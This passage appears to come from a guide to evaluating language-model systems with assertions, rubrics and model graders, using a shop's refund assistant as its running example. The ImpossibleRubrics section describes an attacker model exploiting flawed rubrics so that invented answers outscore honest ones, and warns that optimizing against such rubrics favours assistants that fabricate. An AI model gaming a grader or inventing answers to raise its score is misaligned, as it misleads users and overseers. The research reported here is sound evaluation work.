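According to the paper's summary, SPADE cut the number of assertions by 14% and false failures by 21%. These figures are percentage points. The share of candidates kept fell from 56% to 42%, and the false failure rate fell from 32% to 10%, a relative drop of about two thirds.

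SPADE probably works less well than these results suggest. It chose the assertions and measured them on the same outputs, so the false failure rate was bound to stay under 25%. For eight of the nine products, the researchers also labelled outputs by whether they followed the instructions in the prompt, which were also the source of the assertions. An output that broke an unwritten requirement could therefore hardly be counted as a missed failure. EvalGen, from the same year, tries to address this by having people grade outputs while they choose the assertions.

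It is also unclear how much developers used the assertions. The researchers counted over 2,000 runs of the public version, which generated candidates but didn't select among them. Users clicked the download button in 48 of those runs, though others may have copied the code from the screen.

### Generating a whole evaluation

An agent's behaviour depends on its code and tools as well as its prompt. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes EvalAgent, which starts from an agent's source code and its traces (logs of the steps the agent took). EvalAgent plans what to measure, writes test cases, adds logging to the agent and runs the agent to collect traces. It then writes and runs the grading code and reports the results. EvalAgent is Claude Code, a general coding assistant, with added "evaluation skills": instructions for designing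 evaluations, reusable code, and a way to look up current documentation for software libraries.

The researchers tested it on 20 agents, with tasks from hotel search to network management. For each agent they asked for an evaluation twice, once in general terms and once with specific requirements. An attempt succeeded if the grading code ran the first time and gave meaningful results. Code that gave every output the same score, for example, counted as a failure. All but the source-code-only approach started from traces collected in advance, so the test was mainly of planning and writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, the results were:

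| Approach | Successes, of 40 |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 7 (17.5%) |
| Coding assistant with source code only | 24 (60%) |
| Coding assistant with source code and traces | 14 (35%) |
| The same, but planning before writing code | 12 (30%) |
| EvalAgent | 26 (65%) |

The rise from 17.5% to 65% highlighted in the paper's summary compares EvalAgent with the weakest alternative. The strongest alternative had only two fewer successes than EvalAgent, although Zhou and colleagues say that some of its evaluations ran on dummy data instead of the agent's real behaviour. The approach that scored 30% is the fairest comparison because it had the same materials as EvalAgent and also planned first, but lacked the skills. Three experts compared the two approaches' evaluations and preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of comparisons, with 10.5% ties.

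Most of EvalAgent's 14 failures were easy to fix. Nine came from leaving out one function that a library expected. Without access to current documentation, EvalAgent's success rate fell to 20%. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

Code that runs but measures something trivial is more worrying. The planning approach without skills tested a trip-planning agent by searching its itineraries for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. When it evaluated a careers adviser, its plan called for expert review on a five-point scale, but its code searched for keywords. GPT-4 had taken the same shortcut with "unrelated" in 2023. Between 35% and 75% of the alternatives' evaluations used keyword matching, compared with 20% of EvalAgent's.

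Neither the success rate nor the experts' preference shows whether the grades are right. An evaluation can run on the first try and look sensible to an expert but still pass bad outputs. To check the grades, a team would have to label some of the agent's outputs and calculate coverage and the false failure rate, as with SPADE.

### How good generated rubrics are

Several research groups have compared model-written rubrics directly with human-written ones. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose the better of two answers to a question, for 1,147 pairs. Each model chose without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one that people had written from the question alone. The table shows how often four of the seven models agreed with people's choices.

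| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models judged more accurately with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers picked difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. But the models were clearly much better at applying a good rubric than at writing one. Using more computation to sample 32 rubrics instead of four didn't help GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%.

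Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria in human-written rubrics, and most of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human ones. The generated rubrics often missed requirements that the question left unstated. For example, one user asked for code that would convert every possible query from one database language to another, and the human rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this isn't realistic. The generated rubric instead had criteria about particular software libraries and coding styles, so an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case scored higher than an honest one that covered only some. On safety questions, where the better answer is often a refusal, several methods chose correctly only 25% to 30% of the time with generated rubrics, which is worse than guessing, compared with about 90% with human rubrics.

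*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites this work when describing a tendency to focus on surface features such as format and length. The examples fit that description, but the counts show a slightly different tendency to be strict about things that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues rated 13.7% of the models' criteria as both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of people's.

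Rubrics written by a model can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on how the model generates them. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of choosing between answers, was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the source of the 42.9% figure, also reports 72.4% with a method that breaks broad criteria into narrower ones and filters out the bad ones.

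Having a model expand a human-written rubric can also make model graders agree less with people. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,593 criteria, all written by people, for grading long research reports. It measured agreement between model graders and people with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible grade equal weight. When a model expanded the wording of each criterion with qualifiers and examples, agreement on pass/fail grades fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Across pass/fail grading and a version with partial credit, the drops ranged from 15 to 22 points (hundredths of macro-F1), or 26% to 34% of the original agreement. The paper reports the drop as "15–20%", but these figures are points. Adding only short examples had raised agreement by one to four points.

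Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. For example, a model might add "such as refunds or exchanges on sale items" to the criterion "promises nothing that policy forbids". The shop does exchange sale items, so the longer criterion would fail good replies that offer those exchanges.

### Rubrics that reward made-up answers

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific weakness with 169 tasks that can't be done with the evidence provided. One asks for the probability, as a single percentage, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contain no trials of prevention and don't give this probability, so an honest answer has to explain that it isn't available. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer of 0.0%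 scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

For each task, a model wrote a rubric without any warning that the task was impossible. A second model, the attacker, read the rubric and wrote an answer to score as highly as possible. A third model scored that answer and an honest one against the rubric. A fourth checked whether the attacker's answer made claims that the evidence didn't support. The rubric failed the test if the attacker's answer made such claims and still scored at least as highly as the honest one.

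Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4 mini, and the strongest models generally did better. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three models had already failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the researchers' notes about which claims the evidence supported never failed on these 45 tasks. This is partly expected because the fourth model checked answers against the same notes.

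Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence seemed to help, but not enough. On the 45 hard tasks, Opus 5's failure rate fell from 36% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%, though only Sonnet's improvement was larger than chance would easily explain.

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the model that does the final check. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33%, 67% and 76% with three different checkers. The attacker was also trying to exploit the rubric, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary answer would benefit from the same flaw. They are more relevant when an optimizer, or a training process that uses the rubric as its reward, is pushing the score up. For example, if a customer asks the shop for the exact date a refund will arrive and the policy gives none, a criterion like "gives a specific date" would favour versions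 of the assistant that invent one.

### What generated criteria are good for

The best recent methods still produce drafts that need editing. Rubricon (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) first collects answers to a question from a strong model and a weak one. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates the two sets of answers. It then looks for missing criteria and removes any criterion that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's.

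Tkachenko and colleagues used the finished rubrics to rank eight models' answers to each question and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. Spearman's correlation averaged 0.43 over four collections of questions, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. At 0.43, the two rankings would put roughly 65% of pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers recommend that experts always review the results, and expect this to take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch. If stronger models are more prone to a certain fault, their method, Rubricon, may discard the criterion that would have caught it.

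Human rubrics can be flawed too. Tkachenko and colleagues left the chemistry questions out of one collection because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), an automated method did significantly better on research questions than both human-written rubrics and ordinary generated ones. A carefully generated rubric can therefore be better than a human one, and a team should test its criteria whoever wrote them.

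A few human criteria are more useful than a long generated list. On RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 58.0% of the time with its own rubrics, 75.4% with two human criteria per question, and 85.3% with up to eight. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics a model wrote without examples were usually generic, and that showing the model rubrics for similar questions improved the ones it wrote, though they were still worse than human ones.

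The support manager should therefore write a few criteria before looking at a model's suggestions. Sharma and colleagues had people write all their criteria from scratch because they worried that a generated rubric would influence its reviewers too much. A model can then add to the list. It is good at turning explicit rules, such as the 30-day limit, into code, and at searching old prompt edits for requirements that the team has forgotten. The manager can delete suggestions that don't matter to customers and test the rest on labelled replies.

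A model can also look for gaps in the finished list. In one of Rubricon's steps, a model writes deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric points out the faults, and any fault the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. This step raised the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.36 to 0.39, the largest gain from any step in the first round. The shop could ask a model for replies that pass every assertion but would still mislead a customer. One such reply might state the 30-day limit and promise nothing, but leave out that the goods must be unused.

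## Criteria drift: how grading changes the criteria

Criteria drift is a change in people's grading criteria caused by grading itself. For example, the support manager may write a careful list of criteria and still not think of "says that the goods must be unused". On reading a reply that leaves this out, the manager realizes that it matters and starts failing every reply like it. Drift often improves the criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term along with EvalGen, a tool that uses a person's grades to choose between checks written by a model.

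### Telling drift from other changes

Grades can also change for reasons other than drift. The manager can grade the stored replies again to help tell the reasons apart.

| What changed | In the refund assistant | When the manager regrades old replies |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria (criteria drift) | The manager used to pass "You have 30 days to return them". Then one reply counts the days from the order date, and the manager decides that a reply must say they run from delivery. | Replies without a start date now fail, and the manager can say why. |
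| The manager's attention (careless grading) | Late in the afternoon, the manager skims a reply that leaves out the 30-day limit and passes it. | The manager takes back the pass without changing the criterion. |
| The model being tested | The supplier updates the model, and the assistant starts leaving out the limit. | Old replies keep their grades. |
| What users want | The shop opens a returns desk in town, and customers want to know if they can use it. | Some old replies now fail, because of something that happened outside the grading. |

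*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to votes in which people compare two models' answers and can choose "both are bad". For 17 of 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly, and the average rise was 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend for pairs of other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. The voters had become harder to please, though the votes don't show whether the voting itself caused this.

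If a model does the grading, switching to a new version can also shift the scores, even when the written criteria stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that the size and direction of this shift differed between proposals and code reviews.

Drift and carelessness are hard to tell apart because both lead a person to grade the same reply differently on different days. Research on labelling faced this problem ten years before EvalGen. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) used "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category, such as spam, that can make their labels inconsistent. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that they gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average,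 so each expert changed about 37 labels on average.

If the 37 changes were random slips between "yes" and "no", roughly half would go each way. A split of 30 to 7 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so it would suggest that the person had moved the boundary. A statistical test of this kind found significantly lopsided changes for six of the nine experts. A tired grader who passes everything would also produce lopsided changes, so it helps to ask graders for their reasons too. Something other than labelling could also change a person's mind over four weeks.

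Their remedy was to let people sort the items in each category into named groups and later move a whole group to another category. Someone judging whether pages are about cats, for example, could keep a group called "lions". People who did this revised more labels and labeled more consistently. The support manager could likewise keep a group called "30 days, no start date" and decide on all the replies in it together.

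### How EvalGen works

EvalGen starts with the prompt of the system under test. GPT-4 proposes criteria in words and suggests checking each one with code or a model grader. The user can edit, delete or add criteria, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions. GPT-4 then writes several candidate assertions for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs and discards code that crashes.

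Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen chooses which outputs to show by estimating how likely each is to be bad. It adds up the pass rates of the assertions that the output fails, so failing an assertion counts for more when more outputs pass it. The tool alternates between outputs with high and low totals to collect both good and bad examples. In a test with 16 grades per trial, random selection gave much more variable results.

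When the user stops, EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the grades, provided that its false failure rate is under a set limit. The measure of the match is called alignment. If *C* is coverage and *F* is the false failure rate, then

alignment = 2 × *C* × (1 − *F*) / (*C* + (1 − *F*))

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass. It is low if either number is low, so an assertion that fails every output has an alignment of zero despite its perfect coverage.

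Giving each reply a single thumbs up or down can favor less accurate checks. Suppose that eight of the shop's replies are bad and only two leave out the 30-day limit. A perfect check for the limit catches two of the eight and fails no good replies, so its alignment is 0.40. A less accurate check that also fails two replies with other faults scores 0.67, so EvalGen would select it instead. Four of the nine people who tried the tool asked to grade each criterion separately, which would prevent this.

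### The comparison with SPADE

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, which works without a person's input on the criteria. One task was to extract facts from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal details. The other was to write descriptions of 100 products for an online shop.

| Task and tool | Assertions | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
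|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Medical, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Product, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66.46% |
| Product, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54.35% |

The formula reproduces the table. For EvalGen's product descriptions, 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) is 0.6646. (The main text of the paper calls alignment the harmonic mean of coverage and the false failure rate, which would give about 0.51. The appendix has the correct formula.)

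EvalGen needed fewer assertions than SPADE on both tasks and caught about 36 of the 49 bad product descriptions, while SPADE caught 24. EvalGen used 16 graded outputs per task, whereas SPADE had labels for every output. But both tools still missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions.

The comparison also favours EvalGen because the researchers chose its criteria themselves and two of them had also graded the outputs, which made the criteria likely to fit the grades. The tools also select assertions differently, so the results don't isolate the benefit of human criteria.

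### Nine people and a hundred tweets

The evidence for criteria drift comes from the second part of the paper, where nine practitioners thought aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The system under test extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and described them. Six participants began by asking EvalGen to generate criteria, one began by writing a criterion, and two began by grading.

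Five of the nine participants added criteria, or wanted to, when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

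Some disagreements became visible only in the outputs. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the system should not extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which searched for the "#" character, and its results agreed only with the second participant's grades.

The participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the assertions aligned with their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. According to Shankar and colleagues, the main reason for low confidence was that participants were still unsure of their own criteria. But eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria and said these reflected what they wanted.

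A study of nine people on one task can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. The participants' spoken reasons make carelessness unlikely to explain all of the drift. They were not a random sample, because they had answered a Twitter post about this problem, and even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 86%. Most were grading a task that the researchers had given them, and people who have run a product for a year may have more settled criteria. The study was too short to show whether criteria settle, although Shankar and colleagues argue that they may never do so, because new outputs keep raising new questions, as new cases do in court.

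### Does a fixed list leave something out?

Criteria drift is the basis of an argument against loops that settle their criteria at the start:

1. People discover some of their criteria only by seeing outputs.
2. A loop that fixes its criteria before anyone sees outputs cannot contain those criteria.
3. So its score leaves out something that people care about.

There is good evidence that people add criteria after seeing outputs. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five models to write criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the outputs, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One dietitian added a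 rule against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after reading an output that recommended them.

Smaller observations are consistent with this. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant who was scoring cases by blood loss added the patient's age as a factor after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own rubrics when they applied them to real writing. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues interviewed content moderators, who often start with a vague idea of what they are looking for and refine it as they review examples.

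The word "only" is harder to defend. The dietitians had about 15 more minutes in the second phase, and no comparison group spent those minutes thinking without seeing outputs. If someone had asked them which diets to forbid, they might have said "paleo" straight away. The experts also wrote many of their most detailed criteria, such as limits on added sugar, before reading any outputs. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that people reliably fail to think of some criteria until an output prompts them. The EvalGen paper's claim that it is impossible to determine criteria completely in advance is stronger than evidence from nine people can support.

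The second premise should say "cannot be relied on to contain" instead of "cannot contain", because a fixed list can include a criterion that nobody on the team has discovered yet. A model may have suggested it, as most of EvalGen's users found. The list may also draw on older outputs, as SPADE's does when it uses the history of a prompt, or on the manager's years of answering emails. A broad criterion such as "would not mislead a customer" also covers faults that nobody has foreseen, but someone still has to decide whether leaving out "unused" is misleading, so that discovery happens during grading.

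With both premises weakened, we can conclude only that the score probably leaves something out. How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose that 130 of the shop's 200 replies pass, but 20 of the passing replies don't say that goods must be unused. The score is 65% when it should be 55%. If the next version of the assistant also has 20 such replies, the comparison between the two versions is still sound. But an optimizer that shortens the replies could drop "unused" from 60 more of them without lowering the score.

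The argument also covers only half of criteria drift. The participants who relaxed "every entity" to "most entities" already had that criterion on their list. A fixed list would have included it, but in the stricter version that they no longer wanted.

### Versions, regrading and misleading agreement

The criteria don't have to be fixed for good. The shop can number its guidelines, issue version 2 when the manager learns something, and regrade the old replies under it. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers do much the same when they adjust a marking scheme and regrade earlier work. Versioning answers the objection to fixed lists fairly well, though each version still contains only what people have noticed so far.

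The regrading is easy to skip, and skipping it can make the team choose the wrong grader. Suppose the manager has labelled 100 replies, 80 under version 1 and 20 under version 2. Version 1 accepts "You have 30 days to return them", while version 2 requires a reply to say that the days run from delivery. In each batch, one reply in five gives the limit without a start date, and the versions agree on all the others. The team compares two model graders (the figures are invented):

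| | Agrees with the 80 old labels | Agrees with the 20 new labels | Agreement overall | Agreement after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that follows version 1 perfectly | 80 | 16 | 96% | 80% |
| Grader that follows version 2 perfectly | 64 | 20 | 84% | 100% |

Without regrading, the team would pick the grader that misjudges a fifth of the replies by the shop's current criteria. The manager also passed a sentence in one batch and failed the same sentence in the other, so no consistent grader could reach 100% on the mixed labels. An engineer would waste time trying to close the last 4% by rewriting the grader's prompt.

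The manager may not need to reread all 80 replies. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes that when a definition changes, a program should relabel the cases it can decide exactly and send people only the ambiguous ones. Code could pick out the replies that mention 30 days but not delivery, and the manager could read just those, plus a few of the rest to check the code.

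Unrecorded drift is harder to handle because there is no version number to change. One precaution is to mix some old replies into each new batch. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) takes a similar approach with a system that generates research ideas. It tunes the system to people's ratings from one round, collects ratings of the system's new ideas in a second, and uses control ideas rated in both rounds to correct for the shift in standards.

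### When the outputs lower the bar

A more serious worry is that graders will loosen their criteria to accept faults they keep seeing in the outputs. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to a system that couldn't follow it. The study can't show which explanation is right. The support manager could likewise read forty replies that don't mention "unused" and decide that customers know this anyway.

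Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they had seen criteria drift or overfitting to the outputs. After reading outputs, experts, lay users and models all began to write criteria that described what those outputs already contained. One output opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then added that an answer should say right away whether a product is ideal. That may be a good rule, but it also describes the answer the dietitian had just read. The people in the study also wrote criteria about what was missing or wrong. The models generally didn't, so when a model revises criteria after reading outputs, its criteria are more likely to favor whatever those outputs contain.

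Tightening a criterion carries less of this risk than loosening it, so a team could ask for a stronger reason when a change lets more replies pass. The shop can check "customers already know" by looking for emails from people who tried to return worn boots, but "the assistant never says it" doesn't justify loosening a criterion. It also helps to keep the criteria that people wrote before seeing any outputs, so that someone can see what was later removed.

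### Criteria from where attempts diverge

RubricCraft, a system from Microsoft, tries to find missing criteria by comparing outputs, without asking a person to grade them. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) names EvalGen as the system's closest precedent. Several models attempt the same task, and a model grades every attempt on every criterion and gives its evidence. Another model then looks for differences between the attempts that no criterion covers. Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt writes formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers. Both pass "each total equals the sum of its row", but only the formulas will update when someone edits a figure. Comparing the attempts shows that the criteria should also require totals to update, which was easy to miss in the request.

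The system also looks for criteria that good attempts fail, that give every attempt the same verdict, or that are too vague to decide from the evidence. It then edits the rubric and tests it again. Identical verdicts are a warning sign but don't prove that a criterion is faulty, since every attempt may rightly pass an important safety rule.

The tests used 259 spreadsheet tasks, each with a reference solution. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. This result provides little evidence about divergence, because RubricCraft built those rubrics from only one attempt per task and so had no attempts to compare. Its rubric writer also saw how the reference solution differed from the original spreadsheet, while the simpler method did not. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that the first drafts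 did about as well as the repaired rubrics.

A second version is better evidence because it did compare attempts from three families of models. It changed 20 rubrics that the single-attempt version had accepted without repair. Model reviewers audited 19 of these changes and judged 11 to be for the better, four neutral and four for the worse. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so disagreement between the attempts and the rubric was often a good reason to recheck the reference.

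But the repaired rubrics also passed 61% of the outputs from one model that the reference marked wrong on these tasks, up from 11%. There were only 19 such outputs, and the reference was probably wrong about some of them. In other cases, the repair had excused a mistake that all three models made.

Other methods also let a model extend the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria to rubrics that people wrote. The added criteria include requirements for evidence and rules against needless detail. They show that the original rubrics could be extended, though a model's judgment that a criterion is useful is weaker evidence than a person caring about it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that when a model reviews its own checks without human labels, the checks also drift, and that the review fails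 without some outside signal.

The shop could use differences between the assistant versions' answers to choose what the manager reads. For example, a model can detect that two versions give the same customer different answers about who pays the return postage, and the manager can decide in a minute whether the difference matters. But the comparison will miss the problem if every version leaves out the postage, and the shop may first hear about it from a customer.

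## Agreement with people: what it takes to trust a model grader

When most replies are good, a model grader that passes every reply will still agree with the support manager most of the time. Yet agreement on replies that both have graded is the usual reason for trusting the grader, which determines most of the assistant's score.

### Five measures of a grader

Suppose the manager grades 100 replies and finds 90 good and 10 bad. Grader A fails eight of the bad replies, but also 12 of the good ones. Grader B passes everything. Five measures describe them:

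- raw agreement = replies that get the same grade from both ÷ all replies
- Cohen's kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
- sensitivity = good replies that the grader passes ÷ all good replies
- specificity = bad replies that the grader fails ÷ all bad replies
- precision = bad replies that the grader fails ÷ all replies that it fails

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
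| Raw agreement | 86% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 100% |
| Specificity | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | 40% | None (it fails nothing) |

Grader B is useless despite its higher agreement. For a single grader, specificity is the same as coverage, and sensitivity is 1 minus the false failure rate. Some papers treat the fault as the thing to detect and swap the two names, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

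Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if their grades were unrelated. The manager passes 90% of the replies and Grader A passes 80%, so by chance both would pass 72% and both would fail 2%. Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or 0.46.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people labeled the same outputs for RuVerBench, a test of graders. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.81, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. If both groups had passed 90% of the outputs, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.47.

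*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and doesn't depend on the mix of positive and negative cases. Grader A scores 0.67 and Grader B scores 0. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is the same measure rescaled so that chance is 50%.

A grader that fails nearly everything looks accurate on a test set full of planted faults. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* describes a generated rubric that caught 98.6% of flawed security reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52% on a set with equal numbers of flawed and correct reports.

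Precision suffers most when failures are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of 100,000 replies are bad, and a grader catches all 100 of them but wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. That adds 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven is right. Reading 1,099 replies to find 100 bad ones is far less work than reading 100,000, but a team that expects most flags to be real will soon stop trusting the grader.

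### The MagicSchool graders

MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, had this problem on a large scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 of its graders. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled crisis, unearned praise or a reply that stops mid-sentence. The graders run after the fact and send failures to analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change. A separate system alerts teachers in real time when students write something worrying.

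Over six months, the graders reported about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined every failure and confirmed only about 6% of them. The second model could be wrong too, but failures that another model so rarely confirms are a poor guide for analysts. In one incident, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team spent time confirming that the products had not become worse, which they could have done quickly by regrading old replies.

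The team made three changes. First, most graders now run up to five times on the same reply, stopping at the first pass, and the reply fails only if every run fails it. Most replies still need about one call. If the errors were independent, a grader that wrongly fails 5% of replies would wrongly fail about 0.01% after three runs. But when the team tested this change alone on three graders, the number of failed replies fell by only about 40%, so most replies that failed once failed every run.

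Second, the team chose a model for each grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgments of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 did best on checks of structure and mathematics. Third, the team softened the rubrics so that a reply fails only for a clear and serious fault. The old sycophancy rubric failed replies with three phrases of excessive praise, including replies that praised specific work and then corrected the rest. Under the new rubric, a reply fails only if praise dominates it and displaces the teaching. The team's records suggest that the rubric changes helped most, though the team did not test the three changes separately.

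Softening a rubric can easily go too far, so the team tested the graders on two synthetic sets. The first has 2,482 invented requests, chosen for a high risk of failure and answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measures how often each grader fails a reply. The second has 570 replies written to contain a severe and obvious failure, between 12 and 79 for each grader, and a person reviewed every one. The second set is needed because a grader that passed everything would look perfect on the first. The team rejected one candidate rubric for student safety, which had passed a reply that answered a homework question and ignored the student's "I can't take this anymore, everything is falling apart".

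| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that an audit confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught by the worst of the 21 graders | 73.3% | 100% |

The first audit combined fixed rules with human assessment, while in the second, people checked every flag. Oddly, the more lenient graders found more real failures. The stricter wording that nine rubrics had gained for priority failures may explain this, but the first audit may also have dismissed some real failures. The improvement in precision is too large for such mistakes to explain. Even if the first audit had wrongly dismissed 100 real failures, the original precision would have been only about 3%.

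It is much less clear how many real failures the graders now miss. The team excluded borderline cases from the 570 and kept a case only if several models agreed it was a failure, which favours faults that models can detect. Catching 12 out of 12 is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team chose its final settings using these same two sets, with no held-out cases. Precision on ordinary traffic is probably below 48.9%, because the 2,482 requests were designed to provoke failures. Rohlfs and colleagues accept some missed failures because analysts' time is scarce, and say the same rule would not suit a system that moderates replies in real time.

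### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

A team that only wants to know the pass rate can tolerate a grader's mistakes if it knows how common they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

The shop's revised grader passed 152 of the old assistant's 200 replies, or 76%. Suppose that its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8. If θ is the true share of good replies, the grader's passes consist of good replies that it rightly passes and bad ones that it misses:

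observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. As a check, the grader passes 144 of the 160 good replies and eight of the 40 bad ones, which makes 152 of 200, or 0.76.

The grader's two kinds of error push the score in opposite directions. With these rates, they cancel out when the true pass rate is 67%. The raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below that and too low when it is above. The raw score also understates improvements, since a true gain of ten points shows up as seven. The denominator is Youden's J, so if J is 0, the grades carry no information and there is nothing to correct.

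The correction adds uncertainty because the shop has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from labelled replies. If *p* is the observed rate on *n* replies, *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ good replies and *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ bad ones, then approximately

variance of θ = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

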